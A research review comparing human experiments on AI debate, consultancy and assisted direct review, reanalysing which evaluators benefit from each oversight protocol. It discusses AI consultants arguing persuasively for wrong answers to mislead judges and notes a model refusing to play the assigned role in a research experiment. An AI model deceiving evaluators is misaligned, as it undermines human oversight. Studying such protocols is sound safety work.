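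Each judge first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have built supersonic aircraft or that they have not. Judges who chose the true statement counted as *grounded*, and those who chose the false one as *erroneous*. The judge then answered a specific question, such as whether the accident in 2000 was on a commercial or a test flight, and answered it again after reading the debate or talking to the consultant. The false general statement was meant to make the false specific answer more attractive, and it usually did. Across the human experiments, 67% of judges gave a first specific answer that matched their general belief.

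| Protocol and group | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, grounded | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 6 people | 2 people |
| Debate, erroneous | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 13 people | 2 people |
| Consultancy, grounded | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 10 people | 11 people |
| Consultancy, erroneous | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 6 people | 7 people |

Debate raised accuracy across both groups from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy left it roughly unchanged. The erroneous judges gained 24.4 points from debate, compared with 8.5 for the grounded judges. After reading the debate, the erroneous judges were still wrong slightly more often than right.

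The gain of 24.4 points comes from 13 people who changed to the right answer and two who changed to the wrong one. Taken alone, this split would be fairly strong evidence that debate helps erroneous judges (p-value about 0.007). But Carro and colleagues ran many tests, some of which could look significant by luck, and when they corrected for this the p-value rose to 0.163. They based the size of the study on the interaction between protocol and belief, yet they do not test that interaction in their main text. The tests there compare answers before and after within a group, or one protocol with another.

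Judges who answered a different question after the debate showed a similar pattern. Accuracy rose from 31.3% to 47.9% among erroneous judges and fell from 73.2% to 70.7% among grounded judges. If a debate about the accident corrected someone's general belief about supersonic aircraft, she should also do better on a question about American policy towards them. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate transfers in this way, since final accuracy was almost the same whether the last question was the one debated (57.6%) or another (58.4%). This evidence is weak, because the confidence interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points and 58.4% is not reliably better than guessing. For the judges who switched questions, the two questions may also not have been equally hard.

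The researchers point out that their questions were simple in structure, and difficult only because most people know little about the subjects. They wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them. They needed questions like these to get enough people with true beliefs and enough with false ones, but the results may not carry over to tasks that need long chains of reasoning.

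### Gains and final scores

To find out whether debate suits erroneous judges better than grounded ones, we have to compare its effect on each group with that of consultancy. We can compare gains in accuracy or final scores, and the two give quite different answers for the experiment by Carro and colleagues. The calculations in the next table are our own and do not appear in the paper.

| Debate minus consultancy (our calculations) | Grounded | Erroneous | Erroneous minus grounded | Standard error |
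|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | +10.6 points | +27.6 points | +17.0 points | 18 points |
| Final accuracy | +11.9 points | +10.1 points | −1.8 points | 15 points |
| Final accuracy, with equal starts | +11.4 points | +14.3 points | +2.9 points | 14 points |

The first row uses the change in each group's accuracy. Erroneous judges gained 24.4 points from debate and lost 3.1 in consultancy, so debate's advantage is 27.6 points for them, allowing for rounding, and 10.6 points for grounded judges. The 17-point difference would matter a great deal if it were real, but its standard error is slightly larger than the difference. A rough 95% interval runs from −18 to +52 points.

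The difference nearly disappears in the second row, which uses only the final scores. Debate leads by about 12 points for grounded judges and about 10 for erroneous ones.

The two rows disagree because the erroneous judges did not start level. Those who went on to read a debate were right 20.0% of the time at first, and those who went on to question a consultant were right 37.5% of the time. For any group,

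advantage in gains = advantage in final accuracy + (consultancy's starting accuracy − debate's starting accuracy)

Among the erroneous judges, debate's advantage in gains was 27.6 percentage points, of which 10.1 came from higher final accuracy and 17.5, nearly two thirds, from a lower starting point. The grounded judges started at similar accuracy under both protocols (61.7% and 60.4%), so for them the advantage in gains is close to the advantage in final accuracy.

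Gains from first to final answers probably overstate the effect of debate here. Only nine of the 45 erroneous judges in the debate condition answered correctly at first, and some of this was probably bad luck. People knew little about these subjects, and many must have been close to guessing. When people who guessed wrongly answer again, some will be right whatever they have read in between. Final scores understate the effect of debate, because they don't account for the debate group having started further behind.

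As a compromise, the third row estimates what the final scores would have been if both conditions had started with the same mix of right and wrong answers. To calculate this, we split the judges in each condition by whether they were right at first, and measure how often each group ended up right. On this measure, debate's advantage is about three points larger for erroneous judges, with a standard error of 14. This experiment therefore provides no good evidence of an interaction, but it can't rule one out, since a true difference of 25 points in either direction would be compatible with the data.

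The unequal starts may not be entirely due to chance. Carro and colleagues say they assigned people to specific questions at random, but the conditions appear to have been separate surveys, with average pay of £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for the main debate condition. They also removed some people at random when one belief group was too large. If the surveys attracted somewhat different people, comparing final scores could also mislead.

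The same problem affects the comparison when all judges are pooled. The gain in accuracy was about 19 points larger for debate than for consultancy, roughly twice the standard error, but final accuracy was only about nine points higher, with a standard error of about eight. The evidence that debate improved accuracy and consultancy did not is therefore stronger than the evidence that debate works better than consultancy.

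### Beliefs about a topic and answers to a question

Measuring gains rather than final accuracy makes little difference in the study by Rahman and colleagues, because its two groups of judges began the debates almost equally accurate, at 64% and 62%. Debate's advantage over consultancy is larger for mainstream judges by about 12 points in gains and about 10 points in final accuracy. The two studies therefore seem to contradict each other mostly because the second is read in terms of gains. On that reading, debate appears to help judges with correct beliefs more in one study and judges with false beliefs more in the other.

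Prior belief also means different things across the studies. Skeptical views about COVID-19 hardly predicted whether a person's first answer would be wrong. This is less surprising given that some of the claims were about bats' defences against viruses or differences in antibody levels between men and women, and a person's opinion of vaccines is little help with either. The groups in this study are better understood as people with different views about COVID-19 than as people who started out right or wrong.

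Carro and colleagues linked belief and answer much more closely. Their debaters also had to argue in line with the general statements, so a debate about the accident was also about whether supersonic aircraft had ever existed. A judge in the erroneous group therefore heard direct evidence against the belief that had put her there. In the other study, a skeptical judge could read a whole debate about droplets without seeing her views on vaccines challenged.

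Judges in both studies answered the specific question before the session began, so we can regroup them by whether that first answer was right. The next table gives the share of each group who were right afterwards, which we calculated from the counts and percentages in the two papers.

| Study and first answer (our calculations) | After debate | After consultancy | Advantage of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
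| Rahman and colleagues, first answer right | 85% | 69% | +16 points |
| Rahman and colleagues, first answer wrong | 45% | 46% | −1 point |
| Carro and colleagues, first answer right | 89% | 56% | +33 points |
| Carro and colleagues, first answer wrong | 35% | 41% | −6 points |

In both studies, debate was much better than consultancy at keeping people right if they started out right, but no better at correcting people who started out wrong. Carro and colleagues are correct that debate changed many more answers from wrong to right (19 people) than from right to wrong (four). But consultancy corrected wrong answers at least as often as debate did, and it spoiled right answers as readily as it corrected wrong ones.

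This is because consultancy changes more minds than debate does, in both directions. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges changed their answers in 37% of consultancies and 26% of debates. In the other study, the figures were 43% and 25%. With only two possible answers, switching always helps a judge who started out wrong and always hurts one who started out right. Among the COVID-19 judges who started out wrong, 75% switched to the truth when the consultant argued for it, and 19% did when the consultant argued for their mistake. These average 46%, about the same as in debate, where judges saw both sides. But among judges who started out right, half gave up the correct answer when the consultant argued for the false one.

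The pattern is statistically stronger than either of the differences between belief groups. Debate's advantage differs between people who started right and people who started wrong by about 17 points for the COVID-19 claims (standard error 6 or 7) and about 39 points for the technology questions (standard error 14). The first standard error is probably too small because it treats the sessions as independent, even though each person judged several claims. We found the pattern by regrouping data after the fact, so it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment. Still, it appears in two studies with different subjects, AI systems and designs.

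Nobody could use this pattern directly to assign protocols to individual evaluators, because they would have to know in advance who was right, and then they wouldn't need a protocol. But the pattern suggests that debate's advantage over assigned consultancy should be larger in groups whose members more often start out with the right answer.

### Confidence before and after

An organisation can't tell whether an evaluator's first answer is right, but it can ask how confident she is. Rahman and colleagues grouped their sessions into three levels of initial confidence, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. They reported final accuracy and how often right and wrong answers changed, which lets us calculate the starting accuracies.

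| Initial confidence | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Advantage of debate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 56.7% → 76.7% | 49.1% → 56.4% | +20.3 points |
| Moderate (40–70) | 56.0% → 66.7% | 55.1% → 56.3% | +10.4 points |
| Strong (70–100) | 69.9% → 70.7% | 68.5% → 63.4% | +7.3 points |

Judges with low confidence gained 20 points from debate, while those with strong confidence gained about one. This is only tentative support for giving debate to people who are unsure, because few of the sessions involved judges with low confidence. The reported rates are consistent with about 60 debates and 55 consultancies in the low-confidence group, compared with well over 200 of each in the strong-confidence group. Debate's advantage in final accuracy is 13 points larger in the low-confidence group, but the standard error of that difference is about 10 points.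 Some of the advantage in the low-confidence group also comes from its judges being more accurate at the start of the debates than at the start of the consultancies.

The paper reports p < 0.01 for debate's advantage among strongly confident judges but describes the advantage as only approaching significance. The session counts imply p is about 0.09, which fits that description better.

In the consultancies, unsure judges changed their answers more often than very confident judges, whether they started out right or wrong, as the simple model of belief updating predicts. Among judges who started out right, 41% of the unsure and 27% of the very confident gave up their answer. In the debates, unsure judges corrected 62% of their wrong answers and very confident judges 33%, but both groups abandoned only about one right answer in eight. Debate seems to have moved unsure judges mostly towards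 the truth, although the figure for right answers comes from 34 sessions.

The one hint that consultancy might suit some judges better than debate comes from people who were strongly confident and wrong. Among them, 42% came to believe the truth after consultancy and 33% after debate. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29), so a larger study should test for it. If the difference is real, confirmation bias might explain it.

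In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, less confident judges gained only slightly more from debate than confident ones. The researchers combined people from the main debate condition with people who had read a debate but not yet begun their group discussion, then split them by confidence in three different ways. The less confident half gained between 3.8 and 4.6 points more each time, but none of the differences was statistically significant (all p > 0.15). Because the analysis included no consultancy group, it can't show whether debate is better than consultancy for less confident people.

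Judges' confidence after a debate may be more useful than their confidence before it. Carro and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0% when they kept only judgements with a post-debate confidence of at least 75. With a confidence of at least 85, accuracy was 75.0%, but only 28% of the judgements were left. A developer could accept the confident judgements and send the others to a second evaluator.

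The same filter would be risky after a consultancy, where the erroneous judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 74 while their accuracy fell to 34%. Rahman and colleagues found a similar problem using the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if she was right, 0 if she was wrong). Lower scores are better, and always reporting 50% gives a score of 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335.

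## Do experts and novices gain from different kinds of help?

Both experiments on prior belief used judges from the general public, so we can't tell whether experts would have gained as much from a debate. Researchers often call debate judges non-experts, which can mean that they lack a document the AI system has read, knowledge of the subject, or skill at judging arguments. Most debate experiments have tested only the first of these. None of the debate experiments below compared how much experts and novices gained from the same debates, so the evidence comes from comparing separate experiments and from differences between individual judges.

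### Three gaps

A question from an experiment at New York University (NYU) shows how the three differ. A short computer function splits a text into sentences and counts the ones that begin with the word "I". Does it return 0 or 1 when the text is "Hello world"? (It returns 0.)

A programmer who has not seen the function has an *access gap*. If a debater quotes the line that does the counting, she can answer at once. Someone who can see the whole function but has never programmed has a *knowledge gap*. Quotations add nothing for him, and he needs an explanation of the line and some way to check that the explanation is true. Someone who could follow the explanation has a *judging gap* if she doesn't notice that a consultant has avoided her question, or makes up her mind before anyone has replied to the first argument. An opponent who points out the evasion should help her more than further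 facts about code.

Researchers have mostly studied the access gap because it is easy to create. Julian Michael, who worked on several of these experiments, explains in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that repeatable tests of real expertise are hard to build. Researchers therefore use a "blind judge" who has not read a story in place of a non-expert, and someone who has read it in place of an expert.

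### Judges who had not read the story

The main experiments on the access gap all used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Judges had to choose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, recruited 194 online workers and gave them 90 seconds with a story. Each worker answered questions with the story alone, with the story and short quotations supporting each answer, and with the story, the quotations and a written argument for each answer. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and quotations, and adding the arguments gave no clear benefit.

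The researchers also surveyed 91 of the workers about their habits. Those who said they read the quotations were more accurate in both conditions that included quotations. A quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments, but neither mistrusting the arguments nor ignoring them made a significant difference to accuracy. These results compare average accuracy, not how much each group gained from the arguments.

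The result may have arisen because neither argument answered the other. The same group's next study, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues' *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), therefore added a round of counter-arguments. Judges had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. Leaving out abstentions, we calculate that they were right 81% of the time with the story and quotations, and 78% after also reading both rounds of arguments. When the researchers raised the reward for abstaining, the two figures were almost identical at 83%.

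Parrish and colleagues tested for interactions between features of the task, such as the presence of arguments and the reward for abstaining, and found none, but they didn't compare kinds of judge. They also kept only the better half of 32 pilot judges, based on their performance after seeing the story. The excluded judges might have had the most to gain from the arguments, or been the easiest to mislead.

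In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could not read the story. They saw only the passages the debaters quoted, on average 3.5% of the text, but they could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. The debaters were people, many from NYU's debate team, who also took turns as judges. Because the stories were fictional, judges could almost never work out the answer from what they already knew. The researchers point out that with real subjects, judges would also learn more about the topic with every session.

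When people did the arguing, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of assigned consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued instead, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and it was bad at defending wrong answers.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate had a clear advantage when the AI debaters were stronger. Human judges who couldn't read the story were right 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy, and 60% with no help. In an earlier study, people with unlimited time to read scored 89% on hard questions from the same set, so debate closed most of the gap between judges without the story and readers with it.

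Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. This is only weak evidence against the idea that novices benefit from asking questions, because the judges had trained for weeks and a question about a short story has few technical terms to misunderstand.

| Experiment | What judges could read | Accuracy without arguments | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | The story for up to five minutes, plus quotations | 81% | 78% |
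| Khan and colleagues | Only what debaters quoted | 60% | 88% |
| Michael and colleagues | Only what debaters quoted | About 50% (assumed) | 84% |

These experiments suggest that debate helps people who cannot see the source and adds little for people who can. But nobody measured this interaction within a single experiment, and the designs differ in other ways. Michael and colleagues point out that their debates could always continue for another round, so a debater who lied risked exposure, and that their judges could ask for clarification. Still, if a reviewer has time to look through the source, marking the relevant passages for her is probably more useful than a debate. In the experiment with 90-second limits, people did best with marked passages.

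In his talk, Michael describes *sandwiching*, in which researchers test whether a protocol can raise non-experts to the level of experts. If it can, they take this as evidence that the same protocol would help experts supervise AI systems that know more than the experts do. This assumes that experts would gain from the protocol in much the same way as novices. Debate's success with blind judges is weak evidence about experts, because blind judges could close their access gap by reading the document, whereas an expert supervising a more capable AI system may have every document and still fail to follow the reasoning.

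### Differences between individual judges

These experiments also provide more evidence about judging skill, although the researchers did not set out to study it. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, the two most accurate judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and each judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of this is luck. If the top two judged 18 debates each, a judge of average accuracy would have had about a 4% chance of getting all 18 right.

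We can separate skill from luck using a logistic regression that the researchers fitted to check whether debate's advantage over human consultancy came from changes in who was judging. The advantage remained after accounting for those changes (p = 0.049). The regression gives each judge a general level of skill and a separate adjustment for each setting. If the adjustments vary a lot, the best protocol depends on the judge. The next table shows the estimated accuracy of a typical judge and of judges one standard deviation below and above average in each setting.

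| Setting (our calculations) | Weaker judge | Typical judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Consultancy with a person | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| Debate between AI systems | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| Consultancy with an AI system | 52% | 86% | 97% |

The gap between weaker and stronger judges is 11 points in debates between people and 26 points in consultancies with a person. If we take the estimates at face value, about one judge in ten would do better with a human consultant than with a human debate. With AI systems, the better protocol would vary much more between judges, since roughly four in ten would do better with debate and six in ten with consultancy.

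However, the estimates are too uncertain to rely on. The experiment had 76 AI consultancies and up to 19 judges, or about four consultancies each if all took part. The researchers report p-values for the average differences between settings but not for the variation between judges. The regression identifies individual judges but doesn't include their training or experience, so even if the variation is real, an organisation would have to try each person under both protocols to make use of it.

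Khan and colleagues also found that accuracy varied less between judges in debate than in consultancy. The extra variation in consultancy came from sessions in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer. We estimate that each of the 21 judges had only about eleven such sessions, so chance must account for part of the spread. Scores also vary more by chance when they are further from 100%. With error rates of 12% in debate and 22% in consultancy, this would make the consultancy scores up to about a quarter more spread out even if every judge were equally skilled.

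Debate will probably narrow the differences, though. A judge facing a dishonest consultant has to draw out the evidence herself. Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of the mistakes in human consultancies to a failure to do this, and Khan and colleagues attribute 74% to it in theirs. At feedback sessions, the NYU judges shared techniques such as asking the consultant to extend particular quotations, or presenting the rival account and seeing how he tried to disprove it. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to produce the missing evidence, so a judge who is bad at questioning is at less of a disadvantage.

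Debate helps inattentive or hasty judges less. When judges in the NYU debates between people made mistakes, they had missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of cases and had ended the debate after one round in 25%. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round, which would protect hasty judges with little burden on careful ones. Khan and colleagues fixed their debates at three rounds, but inattention still contributed to a quarter of the mistakes.

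Neither group of judges varied much in judging skill. In the NYU experiment, 15 of the 19 people had at least a year of competitive debating experience. Khan and colleagues kept 21 of their initial 30 people, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their answers. Skill probably varies more among people with less practice, so the interaction between skill and protocol may be larger for them too.

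### Non-programmers judging code

A later project, described in the *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, tested the knowledge gap directly in two small pilots. The five participants had no programming experience, but all had already judged debates for Khan and colleagues.

For each question, they saw a whole computer function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was correct. They could also search the web. The first pilot used fairly easy functions, with GPT-4 Turbo as debater and consultant. The second used harder functions and Claude 3 Opus. In each pilot, each person judged two debates and two assigned consultancies.

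| Correct judgements | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| First pilot (easier functions) | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Second pilot (harder functions) | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The combined totals are 16 out of 20 for debate and 19 out of 20 for consultancy. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.34, treating every session as independent), so the pilots don't show that consultancy suits novices better.

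The NYU team dropped the project but did not treat the result as evidence against debate. They had included consultancy partly to check that the experiment was valid. If an AI consultant knows far more about code than the judge, it should often fool her when it defends a wrong answer, but here it almost never did. In the second pilot, judges gave the correct answer an average probability of 87.5% when the consultant argued against it, and only 66% when the consultant argued for it.

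The team explain this by saying that the models were poor liars. GPT-4 Turbo kept its arguments vague. Asked to justify the answer 1 for "Hello world", it appealed to an "abstract" and "metaphorical" way of counting sentences, which the judge took as a sign that it had no evidence. Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and it sometimes changed sides on easy questions. On harder questions it defended wrong answers more readily, but it also made more mistakes when defending right ones. The explanation is convincing, and it means that we can learn almost nothing from the pilots about how well debate works for novices, because a good test of either debate or consultancy needs a model that can lie competently.

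The judges' written reasons are more informative, and show that they mostly noticed contradictions, evasions and strange claims, such as a consultant's statement that 14 is less than 5. One judge worked through the computation. Practised judges can evidently make up for some missing knowledge with judging skill, at least against weak opponents. An experiment on the knowledge gap would therefore have to measure both knowledge and judging skill. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a good judge for someone who knows the subject.

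Both mistakes in the first pilot's debates were about the same function. It looks like the standard way to convert a number to another base, but as printed it subtracts the base at a step where it should divide by it. Given 8 and base 3, it returns 222, although 8 in base 3 is 22. A programmer who recognised the function's purpose but didn't trace each step could easily choose 22. Questions like this could show whether debate protects experts from their own shortcuts, but the pilots included no programmers for comparison.

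Access to outside sources did not close the knowledge gap. Judges made only about one or two searches per session, and the team considered most of them poor. Several people searched for a variable name, not realising that whoever wrote the function had made it up. Direct review with a search engine may therefore suit people who already know enough to ask a useful question. A commenter on the post suggested that judges could ask both AI systems what to look up. That might let novices benefit from sources without knowing the vocabulary, and it would be easy to test.

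### People who already have some expertise

Professional reviewers can also lack knowledge of a particular subject. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI researchers inserted errors into code and compared how often human and AI critiques caught them. The human critics were contractors with a fair amount of Python experience who spent a median of 50 minutes on each task, but the AI critics still caught many more of the errors.

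The researchers attribute most of the contractors' shortfall to three causes. The most important was that the contractors wrote shorter reviews, followed by their lack of knowledge of the field the code dealt with, and then by the difficulty of the tasks. We infer from these causes that an AI critique should be most useful to a reviewer who knows the field but has not looked at everything, because she can check each point, while a reviewer who doesn't know the field cannot. The researchers compared people with AI critics, so their results show a difference in average performance but not which reviewers gain most from a critique.

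Research on AI explanations suggests that novices could gain more than experts simply by deferring to the AI. Parrish and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that explanations don't significantly improve people's accuracy when the person and the AI system are about equally good at the task. The studies that did report benefits mostly used systems that outperformed people. A novice is more likely than an expert to be working with a system that outperforms her, so deference alone could make it look as if the explanation helped her more. That gain would disappear on the questions the system gets wrong.

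Novices may gain less from debate than experts do when the knowledge gap is large. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate beat consultancy only for AI judges above a certain level of capability. In coding and reasoning tests by Elasky and Nakasako, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. The difficulty of the question may matter less. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a study led by Samuel Arnesen that used an AI judge and QuALITY questions, debate beat consultancy by nine points on both easy questions (82.5% to 73.5%) and hard ones (65.7% to 56.7%). But that judge lacked only access to the text, which a good quotation can provide however hard the question is. A non-programmer judging code can't close the knowledge gap that way, and may be below the level of capability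 at which debate starts to help.

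## Does it matter who reviews answers directly or judges critiques?

A direct reviewer has to find the flaw in an AI answer alone, whereas an evaluator in recursive critique reads others' attempts to find it. Knowledge of the subject should therefore matter more in direct review, because a critique can show a novice which step to check. The main human experiments on the two protocols don't test this prediction. They measure average performance, and most of their evidence about different kinds of evaluator comes from side results.

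### Reviewing answers with a search engine

*Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, reports the most thorough of these tests of direct review. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to judge 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and each had two possible answers. One asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the options differed only in whether they used *klaku* or *krixa*.

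The freelancers first said how likely they thought each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and gave new probabilities. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes without AI tools, they gave their final probabilities. They knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions. Half the freelancers also received research guidelines that GPT-4 had written for checking its own answer, such as looking up the exact meaning of *klaku*.

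Accuracy was 73% with the guidelines and 74% without them (p = 0.19). The published figures are compatible with an effect between a loss of about three points and a gain of about one. A reviewer who accepted every AI answer unread would have scored 75%, so doing the research did not improve accuracy.

The guidelines were not very good, so better ones might have helped more. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its guidelines were likely to point a non-expert towards the right answer, compared with 55% of those it had marked as high priority.

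Motivation may also have mattered. Among the first 67 people, those with guidelines did slightly worse (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). The researchers then began paying a bonus for correct answers and relaxed the rules on how long to search, and the guidelines made no significant difference among the remaining 39 people. Guidelines may distract people who have little reason to try hard, but the change in the guidelines' effect between the first 67 people and the last 39 is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

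### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

A simple form of AI assistance looked much more successful in an earlier experiment. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues let people question a language model before answering multiple-choice questions. These people did better than the model alone and better than people without it.

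Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those conversations and suggest a less encouraging explanation for part of the success. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, and those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. People were most accurate when they had asked the model nothing. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

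Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and the model is right on a share m of the others. Her accuracy is then

k + (1 − k)m

If k is 0.3 and m is 0.75, she scores 82.5%. That is 7.5 points more than the model, which is right on 75% of all the questions, even though she never evaluated its answers and so caught no errors. Her advantage over the model is k(1 − m), so it falls to 1.5 points if the model is right 95% of the time.

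The formula also assumes that the model is no more accurate on the questions she knows than on the others. If the model would also have answered all the questions she knows correctly, its accuracy on the rest would be only 64%, and she would score 75%, the same as the model alone. This strategy works only if the person can correctly answer some questions that the model would get wrong.

The formula also shows how much more novices can seem to gain than experts through deference alone. The next table assumes that each question has two possible answers and that people guess when they have no help.

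| Share of answers known (invented) | Alone | With a model that is right 75% of the time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | +25 points |
| 30% | 65% | 82.5% | +17.5 points |
| 60% | 80% | 90% | +10 points |

Novices gain most and experts reach the highest score, although all three handle the AI's answers in exactly the same way.

The number of messages is only indirect evidence that people used this strategy, because hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes however people used the model. The strategy also can't explain all of Bowman and colleagues' result. Some of their questions were about long stories that people had no time to read in full, so few could have known the answers already. On those questions, accuracy had no clear relationship with conversation length, yet people with the model still did better than the model alone.

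### Which reviewers did better

Recchia and colleagues asked their freelancers about professional experience in medicine and law, whether they had ever learned a constructed language, and how good their English was. These answers went into a regression, which in simplified form is

log-odds of the right answer = β₀ + β₁ guidelines + β₂ time + β₃ (guidelines × time) + β₄ medicine + β₅ law + β₆ constructed language + β₇ native-level English

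Time means before or after seeing the AI's answer and doing the research. The coefficient β₃ measures how much the guidelines changed people's improvement. It was slightly negative (p = 0.010), although the guidelines made no significant difference to the researchers' main measures. β₅ measures whether people with legal experience put more probability on the right answer on average, whichever group they were in. Testing whether people with that experience gained more from the guidelines than others did would require a further term that multiplies law by guidelines and time. The regression has no such term for any of the four traits, so we can't use it to find out who benefits from the guidelines.

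None of the four traits had a significant average effect (all p ≥ 0.26), but expertise could still help in direct review. The regression estimates one effect for each kind of experience across all four subjects, so it treats legal experience as equally useful for surgery, Lojban and law. Averaging across subjects could hide a real advantage for lawyers on legal questions.

The study also had very few experts. Including a small extra group, 16 people reported medical experience, ten reported legal experience and three had learned a constructed language. If the ten with legal experience were split evenly, only about five would have guidelines and five would not. Everyone in the main experiment reviewed answers directly, so even a clear result would only show who should get guidelines, not who should judge debates instead.

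Language skill has a slightly stronger but still tentative link to performance. In the second wave, people with native-level English put more probability on the right answer, roughly enough to raise a 50% belief to 58% (p = 0.036). This was one of several exploratory results. It also compares people's average performance, so it doesn't show whether less fluent readers would do better with a different protocol.

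The extra group of ten people researched the same questions online without seeing the AI's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points, compared with four for people who saw the AI's answers without guidelines. Two people scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while another two scored only 50% and 58%.

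Seeing the AI's answer seems to have moved people's accuracy closer to the AI's. If so, seeing it first would help someone who would score 55% alone but hold back someone who would score 88%, so only the weaker researcher should see it first. Whether direct review or unaided research works better would then depend on the researcher's ability (a crossover interaction). Recchia and colleagues likewise suggest that individual differences may determine whether AI assistance helps.

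The evidence for this crossover comes mainly from four people, none of whom tried both methods, and the researchers did not assign the ten at random. If the ten were otherwise like the 106, they would have both of the top two scores less than 1% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be pure luck. But luck alone would spread scores on 48 equally hard questions by about six points, so the top two people are probably not quite as good as their scores suggest. A larger experiment could first test people without AI help, then test whether the best of them become less accurate when they can read the AI's answers.

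### When research makes a wrong answer more convincing

The reviewers in the main experiment became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. The reviewers had reason to believe the AI was probably right, and they may have counted support for any of its claims as support for its conclusion, even though a wrong answer can contain many true statements. One reviewer of a legal question found several exceptions to the hearsay rule that seemed to fit the AI's answer, saw nothing in favour of the other option, and became more confident in the AI's answer, which was wrong.

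Even an unbiased reviewer could reasonably become somewhat more confident. Suppose she starts out 75% sure that the AI is right, and her search turns up nothing against it. If a search like hers would expose half of all wrong answers, her confidence should rise to 86%, by Bayes' theorem. If it would expose only one in ten, it should rise to only 77%. A reviewer who thinks her search is better than it is will therefore become too confident, even if she treats everything she finds fairly.

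This problem should be worse for novices. An experienced surgeon who checks an operation's likely complications and finds nothing wrong has learned something, because she knew where to look. Someone who has searched for unfamiliar terms for 20 minutes has learned much less, but may not realise it. One freelancer wrote that nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Another, who could not follow a legal question, felt there was "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

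If this is right, access to sources should make experts more accurate but mainly make novices more confident. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the bias they found may not extend to easier evaluations, such as those with expert judges. Research was also of some use to non-experts. Overall, reviewers moved towards the AI's answer even when it was wrong, but less than when it was right.

A reviewer could avoid some of this bias by doing the research before reading the AI's answer. But she might still guess what the AI would say and look for evidence to support it. For example, someone checking whether a trusted AI system is safe might expect it to say it is safe, and start out inclined to agree.

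### Showing the case for both answers

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues tried to make people less deferential by showing them both sides first. They recruited 192 people through Prolific to answer four questions each, on much the same subjects. Participants could question GPT-3.5 freely but could not use outside sources. Half first read an AI-written argument for each answer, which amounts to a one-round debate followed by a conversation.

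Each person answered four questions, exactly three of which the AI had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly. People who only talked to the AI scored 69%, significantly worse than the AI's 75%. Those who had also read both arguments scored 73%. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but people who had read them moved less toward the AI's original answer. Someone who started at 50% confidence in that answer would typically have ended at about 74% with the arguments, compared with about 83% without them.

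In an exploratory analysis, people who read both arguments were also more accurate when the AI's original answer was wrong (p < 0.001), with no clear loss of accuracy when it was right. A small overall difference is expected because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. A gain of 16 points on those questions would add four points to the total.

In the published counts, people across both groups were right about 82% of the time when the AI's original answer was right, and 38% of the time when it was wrong. That 38% represents 72 cases, some of which had little to do with good judgement. In 20 of them, the AI switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation, and another 12 involved things like misclicks or conversations that yielded nothing useful. In the other 40, people had noticed the AI contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or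 both, so they caught about a fifth of the AI's errors through their own questioning. Looking for contradictions will work less well on systems that are consistently wrong or that lie competently.

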